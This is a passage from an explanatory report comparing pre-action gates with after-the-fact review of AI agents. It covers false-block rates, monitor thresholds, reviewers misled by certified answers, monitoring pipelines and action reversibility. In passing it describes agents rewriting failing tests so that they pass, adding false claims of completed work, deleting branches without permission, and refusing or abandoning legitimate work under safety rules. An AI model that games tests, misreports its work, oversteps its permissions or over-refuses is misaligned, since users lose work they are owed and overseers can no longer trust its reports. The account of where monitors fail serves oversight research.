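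a = F(1 − P) / (1 − b)

For GLM-5.2 with the full record, this is 0.126 × 0.471 / 0.923, or about 6.4%. The chance of at least one false block then grows quickly with the length of the run:

| Gate | False-block rate | 10 harmless actions | 38 harmless actions | 100 harmless actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, March 2026 | 0.4% | 4% | 14% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, full record | 2.6% | 23% | 63% | 93% |
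| GLM-5.2, full record | 6.4% | 49% | 92% | 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, policy, request and action | 12.5% | 74% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Auto mode's classifier ran on Sonnet 4.6 at the time, so the difference between the first two rows probably comes mostly from the instructions and the tasks. Everyday coding involves fewer borderline actions than tasks designed to tempt an agent.

The actions in a run aren't really independent. A gate that misreads the request may block every action that follows from it, while in another run it blocks nothing. The expected number of false blocks is na however they are distributed, which gives an exact relation:

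share of runs with a false block = na / (average number of false blocks in those runs)

At auto mode's rate, a run of 100 actions would have an average of 0.4 false blocks (na = 0.4). If every affected run had four false blocks, 10% of runs would be affected. If no run had more than one, the share would be 40%, the highest possible.

*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that false blocks cluster in the same runs. The paper tests a small guard model, PolicyGuard-4B, on 1,070 short runs averaging 3.3 calls each. The model wrongly blocked 2.4% of the calls that complied with the policy. If false blocks were independent, about 8% of harmless runs would have at least one, but only 2.8% did. Clustering may not fully explain the gap, because the 2.4% also counts compliant calls in runs that contained a violation.

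The same guard then judged a summary of all the actions in each run. It missed the violations in 32.7% of bad runs and wrongly flagged 2.6% of harmless ones, compared with 32.5% and 2.8% when it judged each call in advance. Each violation in these tests was visible in a single call, so the guard had little to gain from seeing the rest of the run. Its reported accuracy was 92% for single calls and 82% for whole runs, but almost all of that difference comes from counting calls in one case and runs in the other.

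Repeated decisions can also lead to false alarms when a reviewer checks finished work one action at a time. On another set of runs, averaging 15 calls each, a guard trained by Shang and colleagues read the recorded calls together with their outputs. It wrongly flagged 12 of 18 harmless runs, even though it had to confirm each suspicion in a second check. If the errors were independent, a false-alarm rate of just 7% per call would produce that result. A reviewer can avoid the problem by giving one verdict on the whole run, but a gate has to decide before each action.

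Repeated decisions don't explain every gap, however. They should mainly produce more false alarms, but models mainly missed more errors when they read physics solutions step by step.

### Thresholds, pooled evidence and retries

A designer can reduce false blocks by requiring stronger suspicion before the gate acts. To keep the chance of a false block in 100 independent actions at 5%, the false-block rate per action has to be about 0.05%, an eighth of auto mode's. But a gate that requires stronger suspicion also misses more violations. Shang and colleagues had an untrained model, Qwen3-14B, assign grades of suspicion. If the gate blocked only at the highest grade, it let violations through in 19.6% of bad runs and interrupted 3.6% of harmless ones. If it also blocked at the milder grades, it let violations through in 3.2% of bad runs and interrupted 14.6% of harmless ones.

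That is a 16-point change in misses with the same judge and the same information. It's larger than many of the differences researchers have reported between gates and reviewers, so a fair comparison has to hold the false-alarm rate constant.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) shows how to set a threshold without assuming that suspicion scores within a run are independent. The method takes the highest score from each of a set of successful runs and sets a threshold that only a small share of them exceed. These highest scores already reflect any clustering within the runs. The paper uses the method to monitor whether an agent is heading for a wrong answer, but it would also work for harm.

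A monitor can also pool evidence from many steps instead of judging each one separately. Sadhuka and colleagues compute

Mₜ = p₀(s₁, …, sₜ) / p₁(s₁, …, sₜ)

where s₁, …, sₜ are the scores so far, p₀ is their probability in failing runs and p₁ their probability in successful ones. If the alarm sounds when Mₜ reaches 1/α, the chance that a successful run ever triggers it is at most α, however long the run. For α = 5%, the scores have to be 20 times likelier in a failing run. This guarantee assumes that both probabilities are known exactly. In practice the method has to estimate them, so it sets the threshold from recorded runs.

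Pooling takes time, which is a serious drawback for a gate. The monitor in *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) keeps a running total of warning signs, such as repeated actions and phrases like "going in circles", as an agent operates a desktop computer. With false alarms limited to 10%, it caught 42% of 71 failed tasks, typically 31 steps before the end, and wrongly flagged 6.6% of successful ones. It was weak on failures that happened quickly and quietly. There may be no warning signs to add up before a single command deletes a database.

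Letting the agent try again makes false blocks less costly. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable way to continue after more than half of Auto-review's refusals. If an agent recovers from a share q of its false blocks, the chance that at least one of them stops it becomes

1 − (1 − a(1 − q))ⁿ

If agents recover from half of false blocks (q = 0.5), auto mode's 33% falls to 18%, but GLM-5.2's 99.9% falls only to 96%, so retries can't make up for a gate that makes mistakes this often. The recovery rate could also be lower for false blocks than for refusals in general, because a gate that has misinterpreted the request may reject the alternatives too.

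A retry also gives a harmful action another chance to pass. If a gate misses 17% of harmful actions and judges each attempt independently, an agent that makes three attempts has a 43% chance of getting one through. The real chance is probably lower, since a judge that detects a danger once is likely to detect it again. But an agent can reword its attempts, and Caldwell and colleagues point out that a judge that can't see the earlier attempts won't detect the rewording.

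### What a refusal does to the rest of a run

A false-block rate counts each mistake as one lost action, but an agent may abandon other work as well. In the tests with robot agents, the share of harmless tasks completed was closely tied to the false-alarm rate. When one safeguard received the robot's camera image as well as text, its false alarms fell from 27% to 18%, and task completion rose from 45% to 51%. Without any safeguard, the agent completed 62%. However, the safeguards also let more attacks through when they received the image.

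Dai and Wang (2026), in *AGENTGUARD*, examined what happens to the rest of a coding task when one part of it has a problem. Each of their 100 test tasks combined ordinary work with one planted problem, such as an unsafe request or a missing file. A careful agent would refuse or work around the problem and finish everything else. They ran Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 on each task three times without safeguards and three times with AgentGuard, a set of 15 rules drawn from earlier failures. One rule forbids changing a failing test to make it pass when the task is to fix the program.

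AgentGuard adds the rules to the agent's instructions instead of intercepting its actions, so the agent stops itself. The agent could behave differently after an outside gate blocks it.

| Share of 300 runs | Without AgentGuard | With AgentGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Something improper happened | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| The agent handled the planted problem correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% |
| The agent finished all the harmless work | 49.0% | 42.0% |
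| The agent refused or abandoned legitimate work | 0% | 19.3% |
| Everything went right | 21.7% | 35.0% |

The rules clearly helped overall. But three reviewers, who could tell which runs had used AgentGuard, judged that it had caused harmless work to be lost in 55 of the 300 guarded runs. Completed harmless work fell from 49% to 42%, which could be due to chance, but the rise in unnecessary refusals almost certainly wasn't.

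In 29 of those 55 runs, AgentGuard had also prevented something improper. The agent was right to stop at the planted problem, but it then left legitimate work undone. A score based on individual verdicts would count those refusals as complete successes. In another 100 runs, AgentGuard prevented improper behaviour without losing any harmless work, so the loss isn't inevitable. Dai and Wang conclude that the main remaining problem is getting the agent to carry on safely after a rule stops it.

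## How often after-the-fact review is itself wrong

A reviewer can misread a request or overlook a detail just as a gate can, and knowing the outcome sometimes makes the reviewer's judgment worse. Outsiders can't tell how often reviewers make mistakes in real use. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published anything about reviewing their internal agents' finished work. Neither had published enough to show how well the whole process works. Experiments do show when reviewers tend to make mistakes.

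### Right answers reached by bad reasoning

Of the 237 physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues collected, 83 had a wrong final answer and 24 reached the right answer despite a false step. Those 24 resemble agent runs that end well even though the agent did something improper along the way.

The eight monitors read each complete solution under three conditions: with no reference answer, with the reference answer as an unverified suggestion, and with it certified as correct. The certified answer came with a warning that a correct answer doesn't prove the reasoning is sound. Average balanced accuracy was 0.637 with no answer, 0.712 with the suggested answer, and 0.796 with the certified one.

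The certified answer helped the monitors catch errors only in solutions whose answer was wrong, and they flagged 30 percentage points more of those. They flagged 8 points fewer of the 24 solutions with a right answer and a false step, though that drop could be due to chance.

A judge could get most of this benefit without reading any physics. A program that flagged every solution whose answer differed from the reference would catch 83 of the 107 flawed solutions and raise no false alarms. Its balanced accuracy would be

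½ × (83/107 + 1) ≈ 0.89

That is better than the monitors' average, but the program would miss all 24 solutions that had a right answer but contained a false step. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists a similar weakness, fallacy oversight, among the known biases of language-model judges. A judge with this bias ignores errors in the steps and looks only at the final result.

A reviewer who mainly checks whether an agent's task succeeded can also miss unauthorized actions that happened to do no harm. If an agent deletes branches without permission and nobody complains, it may delete branches that somebody needs next time.

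Twenty-four solutions is a small sample, and most of their errors were minor, occurring in abandoned attempts, side remarks or calculations that didn't affect the answer. The main argument failed in only two solutions. One question was how a mute on a violin's bridge changes a resonance frequency. The model argued that an amplitude would fall and answered "down", which was correct only because the frequency falls too.

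### When the reviewer trusts a false result

In a second experiment, Yeadon and colleagues gave seven monitors 82 solutions with wrong answers. They varied only the answer they certified as correct, which was either the true answer or the solution's own wrong one. The share of solutions the monitors flagged was 66 percentage points lower with the wrong answer certified than with the true one, and 39 points lower than with no answer provided.

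Many monitors dropped a correct diagnosis when they were given a wrong answer certified as correct. In 177 cases, a monitor had located the exact first false step without a reference answer. When given the true answer, monitors passed only 2 of those solutions, but when given the wrong one, they passed 98.

The effect also worked in the other direction. The researchers took 50 sound solutions and, for each question, certified as correct a wrong answer from another model. The share of solutions the monitor flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the monitor blamed a sound step in the middle of the reasoning rather than just reporting that the answers disagreed.

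More capable monitors had the same problem. Claude Fable 5, the most accurate of them without a reference answer, flagged 83% of the flawed solutions in that condition. It flagged only 19% when the researchers certified the wrong answer as correct.

A certificate that is usually reliable, such as a test's official answers, can still be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues closely examined 99 questions from the published test and judged the official answer to be incorrect or physically defective in 16. They acknowledge that it is reasonable to give weight to such a certificate.

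The nearest equivalents for an agent's reviewer are a passing test, a message reporting success and a satisfied user. An agent can sometimes produce the first two without doing the work, for example by rewriting a failing test so that it passes.

Giving the reviewer tools to check the result doesn't fully prevent errors. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a judge that could inspect a database after an agent had moved its contents. The judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, but it still failed the run after reading a false note from a supposed expert. It scored the run 0.70, compared with 0.99 without the note.

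### What the judge saw and what it had to check

Mohammadi built a simulated support desk with a written procedure, which includes checking that a customer is eligible before giving a refund. Four of the six kinds of planted fault do not change the agent's final reply. For example, the agent sends the same polite message whether or not it checked eligibility before giving the refund.

At first, the judge, a 14-billion-parameter model called Qwen2.5, received only the customer's request and the final reply. This text was the same for each faulty run as for the clean run it came from. The judge flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with each of these four faults, but its flags depended on the kind of request. It also flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds. Its score was therefore zero once Mohammadi subtracted the clean runs it had flagged.

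The scores of 0.69 and 1.00 mentioned earlier come from a test of every combination of view and instruction. Here are all four scores on the 200 faults that left the reply unchanged:

| | Told to assess the reply | Told to check each step |
|---|---|---|
| Saw only the request and reply | 0 | About 0 |
| Saw every step | 0.69 | 1.00 |

When the judge saw every step but had to assess only the reply, it still caught every refund made without the eligibility check or for the wrong amount. But it caught only 32 of 50 policy lookups that used an invented product code, and 6 of 50 cases where the agent used the wrong tool. A company that gives its reviewer the full record but asks "Did the agent handle this well?" could miss many such faults.

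However, checking the steps didn't make the judge check the reply. In another kind of fault, the agent follows the procedure and then adds a false promise to its reply. One such reply said the agent had cancelled a linked subscription, which appeared nowhere in the record. The judge found all six steps correct and passed the run with 92% confidence. It always caught one of the four invented sentences, an apology that offered a voucher, but it caught the other three only once in 42 runs.

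The perfect score also came from planted faults. When Mohammadi had the same model act as the support agent in 60 runs, a rule-based checker found 13 bad runs, all of which had ended too early. The step-checking judge flagged only 6 of them, though it had caught 44 of 50 planted early stops. The judge given only the reply flagged 11 of the 13, but it also flagged 18 of the 47 runs the checker had passed.

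An even smaller judge, Llama 3.1 8B, caught 99% of the faults but also flagged every clean run. A leading model would probably do much better than these two small, old models, but no model can detect a fault from a reply that the fault didn't change.

### Records with dozens of actions

The support-desk runs had about six steps, while real agents often take many more. The 1,000 finished runs of ATBench-Pro, the long test in *AgentDoG2*, average 49 tool calls, compared with about two in R-Judge and three in ATBench, which are older tests. Here are the F1 scores of several judges, in percent:

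| Judge | R-Judge | ATBench | ATBench-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| StepGuard | 87.9 | 76.8 | 60.1 |
| StepSafe | 85.2 | 59.7 | 13.4 |
| BraveGuard | 75.5 | 22.5 | 0.5 |
| AgentDoG2, 4B version | 83.3 | 76.7 | 69.7 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 95.0 | 77.5 | 67.8 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 92.6 | 53.1 | 66.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 88.2 | 71.5 | 75.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 80.9 | 63.7 | 79.2 |

Some specialised guard models failed almost completely on the long runs. BraveGuard's accuracy on ATBench-Pro was 60%, but only because about 60% of the runs were safe; it flagged almost none of the unsafe ones.

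Length can't be the whole explanation, because the last three models in the table did better on ATBench-Pro than on ATBench, which has much shorter runs. The tests also contain different dangers. ATBench-Pro includes attacks that gradually change the agent's goal, and duties the agent leaves undone, such as revoking temporary access. AgentDoG2 may have an advantage, since its developers generated its training runs with the same software as the test, though from separate sources. Scores also depend heavily on the setup. ShieldAgent, another guard, has an F1 of 7.5 on ATBench-Pro in one of the paper's comparisons and 49.3 in another.

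Reviewers also had trouble explaining what had gone wrong. GPT-6.1-Sol correctly identified the source of the risk in 46% of the unsafe ATBench-Pro runs and how the agent had failed in 41%. A developer who relied on these explanations would often fix the wrong problem, which weakens one of the main arguments for reviewing finished work, that developers can learn from the full record why a run went wrong.

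### Suspicion of harmless runs

To study length more directly, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, padded shorter runs with irrelevant material. In their scenario, an agent reads a user's email to find out how much she owes her friends, then pays them. The harmful runs contain one of four violations:

- The agent pays an address that differs by one letter from the right one.
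- It pays the wrong person.
- It splits a forbidden payment into smaller ones.
- It takes money from a budget the user had ruled out.

Each harmful run has a harmless twin without the violation. The researchers added searches of email and files until the longest runs exceeded 50,000 tokens. Seven Claude models, from the 3.5 to the 4.5 generation, then rated how suspicious each run was on a scale from 1 to 5. The main measure was

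suspicion gap = average score of harmful runs − average score of harmless runs

In runs of more than 30,000 tokens, ordinary monitors could give harmless runs higher scores than harmful ones. In the longest runs, the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores for harmful and harmless runs was close to zero, so its score was almost useless for deciding which runs a person should examine. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to assess at least 80% of the runs with split payments, apparently because it wrongly treated the review task as a request to help with money laundering.

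The proposed remedy splits the review between two models. The first reads the whole record and lists the relevant facts in neutral language. The second sees only that list, called a ledger, and gives the suspicion score. With Sonnet 4.5, this raised the gap in the longest runs to more than 1.5 for most violations. The weakest model gained little on the harder violations. The neutral wording also sometimes removed the context that made a split payment look suspicious.

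However, the comparison changed the instructions as well as the length of the text. The fact-listing model had separate instructions for each kind of violation. The ordinary monitor was told not to treat an action as suspicious just because nobody had explicitly authorised it, so it could reasonably pass a payment from the wrong budget. As in Mohammadi's experiment, some of the improvement may have come from better instructions.

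Other results are mixed on whether giving a monitor less text helps. *How does information access affect LLM monitors* found that monitors with less information often did better than those with the full record, and that extracting facts first helped more in some settings than in others. But in OpenAI's tests, described in *Monitoring Monitorability*, monitors did best with full access to a model's outputs. A company would have to test both approaches on records like its own.

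### Whether blame after a bad result is fair

People who review finished work can also be misled by the result. Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was after learning it. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 1975, reprinted 2003), students read about an unfamiliar event, such as a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal, and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Some didn't know how the event had ended, while others read that one of the four outcomes had happened.

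Students who didn't know the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. In all 24 comparisons, across several events, students who believed an outcome had happened rated it as more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Fischhoff then asked other students to answer as if they didn't know the outcome. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high.

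FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the study, with 890 participants, and two failed attempts.

Outcome bias can make a reviewer unfair even when everybody agrees on the odds. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one, a physician chooses a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and probably lengthen his life but kills 8% of patients.

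The decision's average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched cases, a good outcome raised the rating by 0.70. Seven students said afterwards that outcomes shouldn't count, but their ratings showed the bias too.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the heart-operation case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023). Participants rated the decision 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The difference remained among the 44 participants who said the outcome shouldn't matter.

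The same mistake could lead a company to make its gate worse. Suppose a gate allows 1,000 merges of customer records, each with a 1% chance of being wrong. As in the earlier example, a wrong merge creates 10 hours of work and blocking a correct one creates 1 hour. About 10 merges will be wrong, creating 100 hours of work. A reviewer who examines those 10 may decide that the gate should have blocked them. But if nothing in the prefixes set them apart, the gate would have had to block the other 990 as well, which would have created 990 hours of work to avoid 100.

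So blaming the gate for one of those 10 merges would be unfair, though the company should still repair the records. Baron and Hershey explain that an outcome counts as evidence about a decision when the evaluator doesn't know what the decision maker knew, because a bad result can then reasonably suggest that there was a warning sign. This applies to a reviewer who sees only a ruined database and the agent's final message, but not to one who has the whole prefix and can look for the warning directly.

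A wrong answer to a physics problem proves that the solution contains a mistake, but a death from an operation with a known 8% risk of death doesn't prove that choosing to operate was a mistake.

A reviewer can learn more from outcomes when there are many similar decisions to compare. If 50 of the 1,000 merges went wrong, the gate's estimate of 1% was almost certainly too low, and the gate should be made stricter.

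When a decision turns out badly, Baron and Hershey suggest re-examining it from the point of view of the person who made it. A company could do this by having one reviewer judge the action from the prefix alone and another assess the harm from the full record. Having a single model do both in turn would be riskier. Yeadon and colleagues had monitors judge a solution and then showed them the certified answer. When a flawed solution had reached the right answer, the monitors withdrew their correct flags 19 points more often than when they were simply asked to reconsider. The company should therefore keep the first verdict even if the reviewer later revises it.

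### From an alarm to a human decision

A correct alarm is useful only if someone acts on it. In the systems GovAI studied, a monitor model reads records of finished work and flags suspicious ones. Further filters may discard some flagged records before human reviewers see them. The reviewers then decide whether the activity is really concerning and how to respond.

Both companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are records written to include harmful actions a misaligned model might take. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these records, but not how many pass the later filters and reach a person. GovAI also considers the match between OpenAI's monitor and its employees' reports weak evidence, for the reason given earlier.

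The chance that a person recognises an attack and escalates it is the product of four rates:

P(escalated) = c × m × s × e

Here c is the share of activity that the company monitors, m is the share of monitored attacks that the monitor flags, s is the share of flagged attacks that reach a person, and e is the share of those that the person escalates. If these rates are 99%, 90%, 80% and 75%, their product is about 53%, so the company catches only about that share of attacks. Someone who knew only the monitor's 90% rate would think the company missed one attack in ten, when it missed nearly half.

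GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of activity they monitor, the share of synthetic attacks that reach a person and the share of those that the person escalates. It also recommends publishing the delay between an attack and its detection, which matters even for a monitor like OpenAI's that reviews a session within half an hour after it ends. The synthetic attacks need to resemble real ones, or the rates will mean little. Some should cause no visible damage, because Baron and Hershey's findings suggest that human reviewers may be too lenient about those.

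## How many agent actions can be undone

Even when a reviewer catches a bad action and someone responds, some of the damage may be beyond repair. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8% of agents' actions appear irreversible. If so, after-the-fact review could work for almost everything agents do. But the figure depends heavily on the definition of "irreversible", which varies among researchers.

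### Five classes of action

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi sort actions by what someone could restore if the action ran exactly as requested:

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing changed | Reading rows from a database | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | The agent puts back exactly what was there | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
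| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a limited cost, reaches an acceptable state | Creating a database table, which can leave a trace after someone removes it | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Closing a browser tab that holds an unsaved draft | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or offset the effect | Sending a message to people outside the company | Act only if a person authorises it |

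An action belongs in R1 only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, the agent can restore it without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A log that contains a record's old value isn't enough if only an administrator can restore that value.

The gate built on these classes refers R2, R3 and R4 actions to a person. For R0 and R1 actions, the user's existing permission rules still apply. The gate treats any tool it doesn't recognise as R4. Once a session has read data, the gate also treats any action that could send data out as R4, unless every destination is on an approved list.

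Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to software. Their draft labels, prepared with AI assistance, were R0 for 62% of the tools, R1 for 6%, R2 for 3%, R3 for 7% and R4 for 21%. When Sufi reviewed 148 of these labels, mostly by approving ratings an AI had proposed, 75 stayed the same and 67 moved to a higher class. Only one of the 31 tools labelled R1 kept that label, so exact restoration may be much rarer than the draft suggests.

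MCP lets a tool's maker attach hints, such as whether the tool only reads data, can destroy something or reaches the outside world. Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints into their classes for the 481 tools they could compare, and the result differed from their own label for 118 of them. The hints can't express R2 because they don't record whether an effect can be offset. A gate relying on the hints would have failed to ask about 20 tools that require a question under the draft labels, and would have asked about 41 that don't.

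The researchers replayed 2,158 recorded runs to estimate how often their gate would interrupt people. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, it would have interrupted them 1,904 times, or about once every five actions. A much simpler rule, which requires approval for any action that changes something, would have interrupted them 1,895 times. So the gate's classes didn't reduce interruptions compared with the simpler rule.

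The gate caught more attacks than the simpler rule only when the researchers treated web page requests as a way for data to leak out. In 29 runs, an attack had succeeded and the researchers could identify the action responsible. The gate would have sent all 29 actions to a person for approval, and the simpler rule would have sent 18. When the researchers counted web page requests as ordinary reading, the gate also caught 18. A replay can't show whether a person would have refused the actions, and the earlier experiment with paid testers suggests that many would not.

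Saving a copy before an agent changes a private file can move the action into R1, so it no longer triggers a question from the gate. In the replay, this removed one question from the harmless runs and 14 from the runs under attack. The saved copies restored the files exactly in all 15 cases, but someone would still have had to notice that they needed restoring.

### One command in several settings

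Whether an action can be undone depends on the circumstances as well as the command. Deleting a file is R1 if the agent first saved a complete copy elsewhere and can write it back, but R4 if the only backup was in the folder that the agent deleted.

If a mail service waits thirty seconds before sending an email, the user can cancel it in that time. After delivery, a second message can correct a wrong meeting time, but nobody can recall a confidential attachment that the recipient has read.

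Disclosing a secret is even harder to undo. If an agent publishes a password, deleting the post doesn't delete the copies other people have made. The company can make the leaked password useless by changing it, though someone may have used it already. There is no similar way to make a leaked medical record useless.

A change can also become harder to undo after the agent has finished, because other people keep working. In a test by Waghmare and Sufi, an agent edited a file, and then a colleague edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's edit in all four versions of the test. A method that compared the three versions of the file removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's. If both edits were on the same line, that method left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

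Undoing an agent's action can remove work that someone else did afterwards. In one database case, an agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the undo step removed the table. The database then matched its original state exactly, so a check for successful restoration would have passed, but the new row was gone. In a test with Git, the agent committed a change and a colleague committed another on top. The standard undo command removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place.

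The browser tests show that a tool's name can be a poor guide to whether its action can be undone. Reopening a closed tab brought back an unsaved plain-text draft in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. A draft in a rich-text editor was lost in all three. When the page had saved every keystroke locally, every browser restored the draft.

### The fourteen branches

The agent's request to delete fourteen remote branches covers several classes at once. The assignments below assume that the agent's account may restore and create branches:

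| Situation | How the branch could come back | Class |
|---|---|---|
| The agent only lists the branches | Nothing has changed | R0 |
| The branch had a pull request | GitHub's restore button | R1 |
| The only other copy is on a colleague's laptop | The colleague uploads it again | R3 |
| The server had the only copy | It can't | R4 |

A command's most serious effect determines its class, so deleting fourteen branches is R4 if even one has no other copy. The gate would then request approval, even if the other thirteen were easy to restore. It would also have to treat the deletion as R4 if it had no information about which branches had copies.

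The agent could make the deletion R1 by first downloading all fourteen branches to a separate folder, provided it has permission to upload them again and nobody reuses the branch names in the meantime. The download would probably take less time than responding to the gate's prompt.

### A ratio of tools and a score for each action

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, came to reversibility through a different problem, that of users who change their minds while an agent is working. They use four classes. Here they are beside the five above and the tiers in *POLAR*, a gate that looks for a way to undo each action before allowing it:

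| | *Can You Undo It?* | *Revisable by Design* | *POLAR* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing to undo | R0 | Idempotent (I) | Not scored |
| Exact restoration | R1 | Reversible (R) | T1, or T2 if it works only under a stated condition |
| Can be offset | R2 | Compensable (K) | T3 |
| Needs another person or outside process | R3 | No separate class | No separate tier |
| Can't be recovered | R4 | Irreversible (X) | T4 and T5 |
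| A sent email | R4 if it goes to outsiders | Compensable, by sending a correction | T5 if labelled as an external effect |

Counts of irreversible actions can vary widely depending on the definition used, as the last row shows. An agent that sends a hundred emails to customers has taken a hundred irreversible actions under one definition and none under another.

An idempotent action is normally one that makes no further difference when repeated, such as deleting a branch. Zhai and colleagues also require that the action leave the outside world unchanged, which excludes deletion. A classifier that overlooked this requirement would make the serious mistake of labeling deletion idempotent.

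They define the reversibility ratio of a task T as

ρ(T) = (available tools in class I or R) / (all available tools)

If an agent has four tools for reading, two for changes it can exactly undo, one for email and one for payments, the ratio ρ is 6/8, or 0.75. It would still be 0.75 if the agent spent the whole run sending emails, because it counts tools, not how often the agent uses them. Zhai and colleagues nevertheless infer that a run of n actions should contain at least (1 − ρ)n actions with unavoidable costs. That holds only if the agent uses the harder-to-undo tools at least as often as their share of the toolset, which the definition doesn't guarantee.

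The main theoretical point is more secure. Once an agent has taken a compensable action that conflicts with what the user now wants, no later planning can avoid the need to compensate for it. If the action is irreversible, the agent can't fully meet the new request. A better model doesn't help, but a different tool might, such as one that allows cancellation.

The paper also proposes a way to limit how much work a correction discards. The agent finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request, returns to the point just before it, and keeps everything earlier. In tests with DeepSeek-V3 on simulated tasks of 12 to 15 steps, this method discarded an average of 0.8 completed actions, compared with 11.4 when the agent undid everything and started again. A judge model scored the results of this method at 3.07 out of 5 and those of a full restart at 3.17,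 a difference that could be due to chance. Continuing without undoing anything scored 2.78. A reviewer who finds one bad action could use the same approach, but every tool in these tests was labeled with its class, so the effect of a wrong label wasn't tested.

*POLAR* replaces classes with a score from 0 to 1. A person first writes down how each tool's effects could be reversed. When the agent proposes an action, the gate assembles the steps that would undo it and scores each one:

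- An exact inverse scores w, the author's confidence in the entry.
- An inverse that works only under a condition scores w if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.
- A compensating step scores w × (1 − loss), where the loss reflects things like a cancellation fee.
- An effect that can't be reversed scores 0.

A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the gate blocks any sequence that scores below 0.80. A compensating step with a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10 scores 0.855, so it passes. However, because the score combines confidence and loss, a value of 0.8 could mean a remedy that is certain to work but leaves a fifth of the harm, or one that would undo all the harm but that its author is only 80% confident will work.

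Kang and colleagues tested the gate with the same six models and simulated customers they had used to test their version of compensation. The average task score rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. On airline tasks, the four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18, while the two strongest scored lower. On retail tasks, Qwen3.5-27B's score fell from 0.38 to 0.17.

The most frequently blocked action suggests why. The gate refused one model's attempts to return delivered items 150 times. The shop can't simply reverse a return, but many customers ask for one. A gate that refuses actions because they are irreversible can therefore block ones that aren't wrong. *POLAR* includes a version that asks the customer to confirm instead, but Kang and colleagues couldn't verify its results.

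Even the airline gains may have little to do with reversibility. In a separate test, the researchers kept only the exact inverses in the airline rules. There were none, so the gate refused almost every change. Qwen3-8B, the model tested, still scored 0.087 higher on the tasks, compared with 0.080 higher with the full system. Stopping a weak model from changing bookings seems to have helped about as much as working out which changes could be undone.

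### Learning reversibility from experience

Earlier researchers tried to avoid handwritten labels by having agents learn which actions they could reverse. In 2017, Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues trained one policy to do a task and another to return to the starting point. The second policy also estimated its chance of getting back, and the system stopped the first policy if that chance was too low.

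In 2021, Nathan Grinsztajn and colleagues proposed a way to estimate whether a change can be undone without having the agent practise undoing it. They trained a model to guess which of two observed situations came first. An intact vase reliably comes before a broken one, so the model can learn the order, which suggests that the change is irreversible. If a door is open before it is closed about as often as the reverse, the order is hard to guess and the change is probably reversible.

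Both methods need a lot of experience, which is easy to collect in a simulator, but a company can't let an agent delete a few hundred live databases to learn which ones can be restored. Records of past work could supply some of that experience, but they may contain few examples of the rare failures that matter most.

### The share of irreversible actions

Anthropic's 0.8% figure for irreversible actions comes from 998,481 tool calls by agents using its models through its public interface. It measures actions that agents took, so it is more useful here than a count of available tools. Claude judged each call from its context. Anthropic gives sending an email to a customer as an example of an irreversible action. The post doesn't divide the other 99.2% into actions that changed nothing, actions that could be exactly undone, and actions that could only be offset.

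The figure has other limits. Almost half the calls were for software engineering, where version control makes many changes easy to reverse. Agents that make many small edits contribute more calls than agents that finish a job in one. Anthropic also couldn't tell whether some actions were part of a simulation. Claude could judge each call only from its context, which often doesn't show whether a backup exists. The data are from late 2025 and early 2026, and agents have since spread into other kinds of work.

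Even a small share of irreversible actions can affect many runs. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible and they occur independently, a run of 38 actions has a 26% chance of containing at least one, and a run of 100 has a 55% chance. The real chances are probably lower, because an agent that sends one email is likely to send several. Users presumably wanted most of the irreversible actions.

The low share of irreversible actions also makes gating less disruptive. A gate that stopped only those actions for approval would interrupt people for one action in 125 at Anthropic's rate, compared with roughly one in five in the replay by Waghmare and Sufi. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because Waghmare and Sufi's gate also stops compensable and hard-to-recover actions, and their runs mostly involved customer service.

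### The cost of a wrong label

Suppose a company gates the actions that its classifier marks as irreversible and reviews the rest afterwards. In the earlier example of merging two customer records, the average loss with an ideal gate was 0.8 hours. With later review, it was 0.4 hours if a repair left 2 hours of harm, and 2 hours if no repair was possible.

Marking a repairable merge as irreversible adds 0.4 hours, while the opposite mistake adds 1.2 hours, three times as much. The company should therefore leave a merge for later review only if it is more than 75% sure that a repair would work.

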